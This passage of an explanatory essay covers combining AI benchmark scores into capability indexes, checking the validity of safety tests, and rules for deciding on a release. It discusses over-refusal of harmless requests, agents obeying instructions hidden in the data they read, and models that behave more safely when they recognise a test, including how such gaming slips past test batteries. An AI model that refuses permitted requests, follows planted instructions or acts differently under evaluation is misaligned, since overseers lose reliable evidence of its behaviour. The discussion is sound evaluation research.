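The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average, for its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the published index score is 26.0.

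Anybody can check that sum, but checking an ECI value requires running Epoch's public code on the whole dataset. However, a weighted average needs a result for every test, and its weights depend on someone's opinion of what matters. Equal weights did well in the research on formulas, but there is no outcome for "intelligence" to test them against.

The benchmarks also become too easy, so Artificial Analysis keeps replacing them. In January 2026 it swapped three older tests for new ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 although no model had become worse, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to long tasks in which models use tools. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the models that grade the answers,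 which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely unchanged. Claude Opus 5 led at that point with 63. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two-point difference measures progress only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

One part of the index is an Elo rating, which scores models by comparing them with one another, as in chess. These ratings can change as new models arrive, much as Elm and Fir changed the ranking of Birch and Cedar. Raschka reports that Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing the rating it uses in a model's official total.

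Revisions affect the ECI less abruptly. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can slightly move a model's ECI score even when its own benchmark scores haven't changed. The largest change so far only relabelled the scale. GPT-5's ability was 2.65 in the paper by Ho and colleagues, which set zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and is now 150. A developer comparing a new model with an old one should keep the individual benchmark scores and recompute both totals under the same version of the index.

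### One ability or several?

The ECI formula gives each model a single ability value, so a model with a higher expected score than another on one benchmark must have a higher expected score on all of them. Ash beats Cedar on puzzles but loses to it on the other two tests, so the formula treats part of that pattern as noise.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that they chose it for simplicity. It still fits quite well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions tended to group by company, which random noise wouldn't cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

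Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further abilities with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores, called components, that account for most of the differences between models. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variance. The second captured only slightly more variance than it would in random data. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating computers and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this description as Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the first component look more dominant than it is.

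A single strong component has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves everything a model does. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and rise together only because companies pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. The difference matters for safety because, if the abilities are separate, a company could train a model to be much better at hacking and nobody could tell from its other scores. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the contingent case.

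Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 5,000 models on six older benchmarks and found one common factor, which correlated at 0.94 with the total score. It also reconstructed all six scores closely from less than 3% of the questions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover.

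In 2026, researchers extended Epoch's model to four abilities and added people as test-takers. Most people solve abstract puzzles easily and do badly on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, and a single ability can't explain both patterns. The extended model predicted held-out scores better than a model with one ability. Its four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. But only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. One ability is therefore probably too few, but the public data are too sparse to identify several reliably.

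### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even if one ability were enough, the size of the gaps between models would depend partly on the choice of *S*. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection at length and points out that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. With the logistic function, increases from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% on a benchmark are equal steps in ability. If Epoch had used the cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar shape, the third step would be about a fifth smaller than the first.

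The order of the models would hardly change, but claims about speed might, such as the finding that the ECI has risen faster since 2024. The essay suggests that part of this acceleration could come from the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared around then, mostly on mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. The new benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. The essay calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI maintains that a rise of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The published intervals don't settle the dispute, because they assume that the formula is correct.

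### What an index can tell reviewers

An index is most useful for following the general trend and for comparing models. Epoch AI uses the ECI to estimate that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have been about four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. The ECI also agrees well with a measure that doesn't come from benchmark averages. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. In the data of Ho and colleagues, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. (Newer models do better on both measures, which accounts for some of the agreement.)

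Developers can build such an index privately. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, describes one with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link this data to Epoch's public data, so reviewers should be careful about comparing values from the two indexes.

An index is much worse at revealing a rise in just one dangerous skill. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of twenty benchmarks, and its successor differs only in scoring 90% on the one that tests writing attack code. With equal weights, the average rises from 50% to 52%, just as it would if the successor were two points better on every benchmark. If all twenty benchmarks have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1, an index like the ECI rises by 0.8 points, far less than the uncertainty of about three points either way in the published value for Claude Fable 5.

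Epoch AI has therefore measured hacking skill separately, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber ECI for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack, so even this narrower index could hide differences in how well models find weaknesses, a separate skill that an attacker also needs.

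Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales each domain index to the general one, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. Comparing the two indices therefore can't show whether a skill is improving faster than general ability across all models. Reviewers have to look at individual test results to see that.

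Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their field, so a low score isn't reassuring either. PYMNTS reported on one specialised model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, in the same week that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and OpenAI had restricted it to approved security customers.

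## Whether safety tests can be added together

Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, so a single index describes models fairly well. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of safety tests, since a model that refuses every request for malware may still cheat on programming tasks. Before adding safety scores into one total, a developer should therefore check that tests with the same label, such as "refusal", rank models in a similar order, and that they agree with one another more than with tests of other things. If they agree just as well with capability benchmarks, their total is only another capability index. Social scientists call these two checks *convergent* and *discriminant validity*.

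### Do tests with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran both checks on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middle one, and four whose scores seemed to depend on the answer format.

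On the remaining 48, the average correlation between rankings from tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability tests than for safety tests. Many pairs of tests labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" (judging whether a text is harmful) had correlations near or below zero. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

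The choice of models, which also affected Epoch's correlations, may explain part of the gap. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and they may differ much less in safety than in capability.

The researchers also analysed answers to individual questions with item response theory, the method behind Epoch's capability index. They tried to predict a model's answers on two benchmarks from one shared ability, then from a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 for capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for safety tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These gains are small but consistent with the rankings.

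Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between measures doesn't necessarily mean they are badly designed, because many safety concepts may have several parts that vary separately. They mention the Apgar score, the five-sign total for newborns described earlier. Its signs don't have to rise and fall together for the total to be useful.

A developer could build a safety total the same way as a capability index, but it would mean something different. When tests agree because they measure one property, one test can partly stand in for another, and averaging reduces their independent errors. Tests of unrelated faults can't replace one another, and somebody has to decide how bad each fault is. If bias and helping people make weapons are unrelated, for example, a good result on bias is no evidence about whether the model helps people make weapons.

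How tests are scored also affects which ones agree. Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a label or a scoring format. A shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared label (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all other tests, a shared format became an even stronger predictor and a shared label no longer predicted agreement. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests that ask for a written reply. Some of the agreement between safety tests may therefore come from errors the graders share.

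### Do they measure more than capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A company could therefore present a gain in capability as progress on safety.

The later study, by Desai and colleagues, supports this for some kinds of test. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In a typical question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average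 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

But more capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. One of these tests, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help somebody make weapons, so a model that knows more looks more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't know the answers or that it won't give them, and the two cases would call for different safeguards.

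Even on a single safety test, the overlap with capability can depend on how researchers score the answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' results on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with their results on R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for R-Judge's usual score, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe, even though both measures used the same R-Judge answers.

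*Safetywashing* identified a real problem, but not all safety scores track capability. The clearest exceptions are tests of refusal and *over-refusal* (refusing harmless requests), whose scores behave very differently from capability scores. However, adding refusal and over-refusal scores together causes another problem.

### Which way each score points

A model scores well on a refusal test by refusing harmful requests, and on an over-refusal test by answering harmless requests that look harmful. A higher score is better on both, so averaging them seems natural. Here are three fictional models.

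| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Average after reversing the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| Lenient | 45% | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Discerning | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The strict and lenient models get the same average although they fail in opposite ways, because the strict model's extra refusals gain as many points on the first test as they lose on the second. If the developer adds a second refusal test with the same results as the first, the strict model's average rises to 78% and the lenient model's falls to 62%. The strict model now looks safer only because the developer measured refusals twice. (The fictional twelve-test review has three tests of refusals and none of over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would pass all three.)

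If the second test is reversed, it counts the harmless requests a model refuses. The average then measures how readily a model refuses any request. The strict model ranks highest, the lenient one lowest, and the discerning model, which is the best of the three, ranks in the middle.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, showed how much the direction matters on three real benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure refusal of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal. The researchers estimated an ability for each model on each benchmark. The first two correlated at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were −0.77 and −0.67. The mean of the three correlations is

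$$\frac{0.89-0.77-0.67}{3}=-0.18$$

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes the sign of the last two, and the mean becomes 0.78.

The reversal also made the total much easier to estimate from a short test. The researchers gave each model 25 questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. The correlation between the ranking from this short test and the ranking from the full benchmarks was 0.79 with the original scores and 0.96 after the reversal. In the original total, the differences between models largely cancel out, but the random error from asking only 25 questions doesn't. If all three scores are standardised, their sum has a variance of 3 + 2(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67), or 1.9, before the reversal and 7.7 after it.

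This recovery figure shows how well a short test reproduces a longer one, but not whether either measures safety in real use. The reversed total would also give a model credit for refusing a harmless medical question. A developer can use that total to describe how strict a model is, but judging whether the model is acceptable requires both original scores and an opinion about how the two kinds of error compare.

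That comparison also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose refusing a harmless request counts as 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful one counts as 20. If 100 of every 1,000 borderline requests are harmful, the strict model's errors total 595 units and the lenient model's total 1,145. If only 10 are harmful, the totals are about 555 and 160, and the lenient model is better. The test scores are the same in both cases, so no fixed average of them could identify the better model in both.

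Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also analysed eight safety benchmarks together, using 134 models. One common factor accounted for 47% of the differences between models' abilities, and three accounted for 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. The tests' labels were a poor guide to how they grouped, as three of the five labelled "harm refusal" belonged to the first factor, one to the second and one to the third.

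The scoring method, however, matches the grouping exactly. Language models graded all four tests in the first group. A text classifier and a text-similarity measure graded the two in the second, and a search for set phrases graded the two in the third. With only eight tests, this could be a coincidence, but it fits Desai and colleagues' finding that scoring format predicts agreement. Regrading all eight tests with one method would show how much of the pattern comes from the tested models' behaviour.

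### Tests of agents

An AI agent can do things like send emails and run programs, so its safety tests cover its actions as well as what it says. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with two tests in which the model acts. InjecAgent tests whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had results on all three tests.

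The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Two unrelated rankings of 18 models would have a correlation at least that far from zero more than a third of the time. A check against random data found no common factor worth keeping, though the researchers say their sample is too small to support any claim about underlying factors. They expected disagreement because the tests measure different behaviours. They conclude that one of these scores can't replace another when a developer ranks models.

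Small samples can also suggest relationships that aren't there. Across seven models, AgentHarm and one R-Judge score had a correlation of −0.64, as if models had to trade one kind of safety for the other. Across 18 models, it was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Some of the individual scores are hard to interpret even before anyone adds them. R-Judge's usual score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe is right 52.7% of the time and catches all the unsafe ones. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task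 and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models tested, got the safest score, and a more capable successor that attempted the same tasks might score much worse.

The audit did find agreement when two tests covered nearly the same behaviour. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge, with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with disguised harmful requests. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that developers are more likely to get a sound total by adding up narrow groups of tests than by adding up everything labelled "safety".

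*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier study that used more recent models. It tested twelve models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. This table shows four of the twelve models, and higher scores are less safe.

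| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They report 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so there is no sign of agreement. The published scores seem to give about 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, which leads to the same conclusion. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so nobody should expect close agreement. InjecAgent also added almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the twelve models scored zero on it.

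The AgentDojo column is puzzling, though, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 apparently gave in to every attack on AgentDojo and to none on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues take this as real vulnerability in capable models that follow every instruction they read. But the table would look the same if someone had recorded the AgentDojo scores the wrong way round. Reversing that column raises *W* to about 0.56, which chance would produce less than 2% of the time. Until someone checks the run logs, I wouldn't put much weight on the study's headline result.

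### An error that every test shares

Reversing a score or changing the weights can't correct an error that affects every test in the same way. The most worrying source of such error is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently than it does in use. In the OpenAI study described earlier, a model recognised nearly all the transcripts from traditional safety tests as tests. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to change its behaviour, but doesn't prove that it does.

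Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in real use. It recognises 98% of test questions as tests, and when it does, it refuses 99% of harmful requests. Ten tests with 500 questions each would put its refusal rate at about 98.8%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, although the real rate is almost nine points lower. Ten more such tests would narrow the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the real rate, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the tests share. A single test of 100 requests that the model couldn't distinguish from real use would be far more useful, because it would give an estimate near 90%, with a margin of about six points.

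The two checks at the start of this section can't detect evaluation awareness, where models behave better because they recognise a test. If every model improves by the same amount when tested, the rankings don't change. If some models recognise tests more often than others, their scores will be inflated on all the tests, and the tests will agree more. High agreement between safety tests could therefore partly reflect evaluation awareness. Using different kinds of benchmark may not help much if they all look artificial. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 run in simulated or simplified environments, and they say that nobody has validated benchmark results against incidents in real deployments.

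Auditors can look for signs of the problem in a model's pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either throughout a test or only in part of it. One check looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it detected at least 90% of runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with uniform caution, because a uniformly cautious model gives much the same answers as one that really is strict. Combined with a second check, which compared the model with its own earlier results, it detected 94% to 97% of runs of every type.

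These rates come from about 30 runs of each type, and from models following an instruction. A model that had learned to behave differently in tests might be harder to catch. The second check needs earlier results that reflect the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model recognised those tests too, its old and new results would match, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the tests, such as a sample of what the model does in real use.

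## Rules that turn many results into a yes or no

Reviewers who have good evidence still need a rule for turning it into a decision. The main rules are these:

- *Any alarm*: stop the release if at least one test goes outside its limit.
- *k of n*: stop it if at least *k* of the *n* tests do.
- *Weighted sum*: multiply each result by a weight, add them up, and stop the release if the total passes a limit.
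- *Worst result*: put all the results on one scale of risk and judge the model by the highest.

The rules overlap. If every test has the same limit on the common scale, judging by the worst result gives the same yes or no as the any-alarm rule. It also shows how far outside the limit the model went. A *k*-of-*n* rule is a weighted sum in which each failure counts as 1 and each pass as 0. The fictional review had three failures in twelve tests, so a *k*-of-*n* rule would stop the release if *k* is 3 or less and allow it if *k* is 4 or more.

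### When a good result may offset a bad one

A weighted sum lets good results cancel bad ones. In the earlier example, version B saved an attacker an unusual amount of time (+1.0) but resisted attacks on its refusals very well (−1.5), and its total was +0.5. With a limit of 0.8, version B would be released under the weighted sum but not under the worst-result rule. The any-alarm rule allows no failures, while a *k*-of-*n* rule allows up to *k* − 1 but gives no extra credit for passing a test by a wide margin.

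Letting one result offset another makes sense when the tests measure the same thing. If one test of hacking skill gives a high score and three others give low ones, the low scores are evidence that the high one was a mistake. Offsetting can also make sense when one property reduces the harm that another could do, as good safeguards reduce the harm from hacking skill. The risk is then closer to a product than a sum, because it depends on what the model can do and on how often somebody gets it to do it.

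Offsetting one kind of harm against another is harder to defend. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if the organisation has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer could use it to accept more risk from cyberattacks because the risk from pathogens had fallen. That requires estimates of both harms in the same units, which standardised scores don't provide. Standardised scores can also be negative, so an excellent result on bias would seem to reduce the danger from a pathogen. Expected harms can't be negative, so if pathogens account for 50 units and cyberattacks for 10, eliminating the cyberattacks still leaves 50. Reviewers could therefore add up results only within each kind of harm and give each kind its own limit.

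### Twelve independent tests

Suppose each of the twelve tests gives a false alarm on 5% of safe models and catches 60% of dangerous ones, and the results are independent once we know which kind of model it is. If *q* is the chance of an alarm on one test, the chance of at least *k* alarms is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}$$

If twelve independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a rule that blocks a model after any alarm will stop 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, of safe models. Requiring two alarms reduces that to 12%, and the rule still catches more than 99.9% of dangerous models, because a dangerous model sets off about seven alarms on average.

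Cancer screening produces false alarms in the same way. *Cumulative incidence of false-positive results in repeated, multimodal cancer screening* (Croswell, Kramer, Kreimer and colleagues, 2009) found that 5.7% of men had received a false positive after one test and 46.4% after eight. A developer can also reduce false alarms by setting stricter criteria for an alarm on each test. According to the model in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, if a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people each time, about 40% of those screened every two years from age 50 would get a false positive by 74. If it flags 2%, about 18% would. With twelve AI tests, the same change would reduce false stops under the any-alarm rule from 46% to 22%, though stricter criteria would usually miss more dangerous models too.

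### Dangerous models that look safe

The 99.9% figure assumes that the test results are independent. They would not be if, on every test, one dangerous model in five set off alarms only as often as a safe model does, for instance because it recognised tests.

| Stop the release after | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models caught, all tests independent | Dangerous models caught, one in five looks safe |
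|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 46% | 99.998% | 89% |
| 2 alarms | 12% | 99.97% | 82% |
| 3 alarms | 2% | 99.7% | 80% |
| 4 alarms | 0.2% | 98.5% | 79% |

Under the two-alarm rule, detection falls to 0.8 × 99.97% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 82%. The any-alarm rule appears to do better only because it stops disguised models by accident, at the same rate as it stops safe ones.

More tests of the same kind don't help. With 24 tests and a three-alarm rule, the developer would still stop 12% of safe models and catch 82% of dangerous ones. Adding one test that also works on disguised models would help far more. If a thirteenth test catches 60% of dangerous models, whether or not they are disguised, and the developer also stops any model that fails it, detection rises to 93% and false stops rise to 16%.

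The number of alarms also gives a probability of danger. With a base rate of 10%, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Alarms out of 12 | Probability of danger, all tests independent | Probability of danger, one in five looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% |

A clean sheet means a chance of danger of about one in 290,000 if the tests are independent, and one in 46 if a fifth of dangerous models can pass as safe. A hundred more clean results from similar tests would leave it at one in 46. (Three failures, as in the fictional review, would be mildly reassuring under either assumption. This looks odd until one remembers that a dangerous model usually fails about seven.)

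### How costs set the threshold

To choose between these rules, the developer needs to know what probability of danger is too high. The simple threshold given earlier, 1/(1 + *k*), assumed that correct decisions cost nothing (*k* there was the badness of a missed detection, not a number of alarms). Doctors use a more general version, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations. If holding a model back takes the place of treatment, and danger the place of disease, the expected utilities at a probability of danger *p* are

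$$EU_{\text{hold}}=pU_1+(1-p)U_2\qquad EU_{\text{release}}=pU_3+(1-p)U_4$$

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the values of holding back a dangerous model and a safe one, and *U*₃ and *U*₄ are the values of releasing them. Write *B* for what holding back gains if the model is dangerous, *U*₁ − *U*₃, and *C* for what it costs if the model is safe, *U*₄ − *U*₂. The two options are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold is

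$$p^*=\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If holding back any model forgoes $20 million of benefits and releasing a dangerous one causes $200 million of harm, then *C* is 20 and *B* is 200 − 20, or 180, so the threshold is 10%. If the harm is $2 billion instead, the threshold is 1%. Nobody knows these amounts precisely for an AI release, but a tenfold difference in the assumed harm changes the threshold about tenfold, so reviewers should at least state their assumptions.

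At a threshold of 10%, the rule that follows from the table above is to stop at four alarms, whether or not some dangerous models look safe. If the tests are independent, the stricter two-alarm rule would stop models with a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, which makes sense only if a wrong release is more than 300 times as bad as a wrong delay.

### Results that could change the decision

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. Similarly, a signal is useful in deciding on a release only if at least one possible result would move the probability across the threshold.

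If one dangerous model in five looks safe, even a model with no alarms has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. At the 1% threshold, the developer should therefore hold back every model, whatever the twelve tests show. The tests have no value for this decision, although they would be very informative about most dangerous models.

The thirteenth test, the one that isn't fooled, would have no decision value on its own either. Passing it lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 4.5%, which is still too high. Passing all thirteen lowers it to 0.93%, so the developer can release the model. Reviewers who assessed the twelve tests and the thirteenth separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth running.

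Decision value also depends on the results so far. Under the any-alarm rule, once one test fails, the remaining tests can't affect the release decision. They could still help engineers find out what is wrong with the model, which may be reason enough to run them.

### Testing in stages

If results arrive one at a time, a developer can begin with cheap tests and run the expensive ones only if the decision is still in doubt. Doctors order more tests only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds, according to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*. They stop testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, because the disease is too unlikely to justify more tests, and treat without further testing if it is above the upper one.

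Suppose an expensive test, such as a month of attacks by outside specialists, fails 90% of dangerous models, disguised ones included, and 5% of safe ones. A failure multiplies the odds of danger by 18, and a pass divides them by 9.5. With a release threshold of 10%, the test could change the decision only if the probability beforehand was between 0.6% and 51%. (The price of the test narrows that range, because a small improvement in the decision may not be worth a month's work.)

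If the twelve cheap tests are independent, only models with exactly three alarms fall in this range, about 1.7% of all models. If one dangerous model in five is disguised as safe, the range covers every model with three alarms or fewer, or 92% of all models. A developer who assumes independence will therefore skip the expensive test for models with fewer than three alarms, which include nearly all the disguised ones.

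Staged testing can miss problems even when no models are disguised. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* found that using a follow-up test only after a positive first test produced fewer false positives but missed more disease than running both tests together, because a case that the first test misses never reaches the second. An AI developer could send a random sample of the models that pass the cheap tests to the expensive stage to estimate how many problems the cheap tests miss. With only a few important releases a year, it would probably learn more by testing all of them.

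### Single alarms and summed scores in hospitals

Hospitals have measured how such rules perform on real cases. Nurses in Britain use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives a patient's breathing, pulse and other vital signs up to three points each and adds them up. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets the threshold for an urgent response at a total of 5 and for an urgent or emergency response at 7. A score of 3 on any single sign also triggers an urgent ward-based response, so NEWS combines a weighted sum with an any-alarm rule.

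In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues used nearly 943,000 sets of measurements from a hospital trust in Portsmouth to calculate what the single-sign rule added. Calling a doctor at a total of 5 would have meant 220 calls a day and given warning of 93.6% of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Also calling one for any single score of 3 would have meant 307 calls a day and given warning of 96.3%. That is 40% more calls, or roughly 1,000 extra calls for each additional patient detected, and the data can't show whether an earlier call would have saved that patient.

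Some single alarms did deserve a response. A body temperature of 35°C or below carried a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping single-sign triggers but setting them at more extreme values than those that now score 3. This fits the earlier suggestion that a developer list in advance the few findings that override the total.

Smith, Prytherch and colleagues compared NEWS with 44 sets of any-alarm criteria on 2.2 million sets of measurements (*A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, 2016). All 44 would have produced more calls than NEWS for the same level of detection. Both studies come from Portsmouth and share most of their authors, several of whom had ties to the company whose software recorded the measurements. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues found a similar trade-off among 511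 frail older patients in Belgium (*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, 2025). Adding the single-sign rule to NEWS raised the number of alerts from 523 to 879 and detection from 30% to 36%. Only about one in ten of the extra alerts came before a deterioration.

Alarms on single signs can still detect much more than a summed score. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, single-sign alarms gave early warning of 13 of 15 complications (87%), compared with only 27% for a summed score of 5 based on nurses' measurements. But the single-sign alarms came from sensors that measured continuously, so the difference isn't due to the rule alone. Also, 84% of those alarms were false.

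These studies support the general arithmetic of adding triggers, but not any particular rule for AI. The Portsmouth researchers could check their score against thousands of known outcomes, and patients don't adjust their pulse because they recognise a test. A nurse who misses a warning sign may catch it at the next measurement a few hours later, but a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A false alarm in a hospital takes up one doctor's visit, while one at a developer could take up months. NEWS also performs differently between hospitals. The chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't was 88% in the second Portsmouth study, but only 62% to 65% for patients without suspected infection in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, which used records from Illinois and California and a somewhat different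 outcome.

### When people stop responding

A rule that gives many false alarms may also catch fewer real dangers than calculated, because people learn to ignore it. Hospital staff call this *alarm fatigue*. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds gave more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and judged 89% of them false. The paper also describes a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

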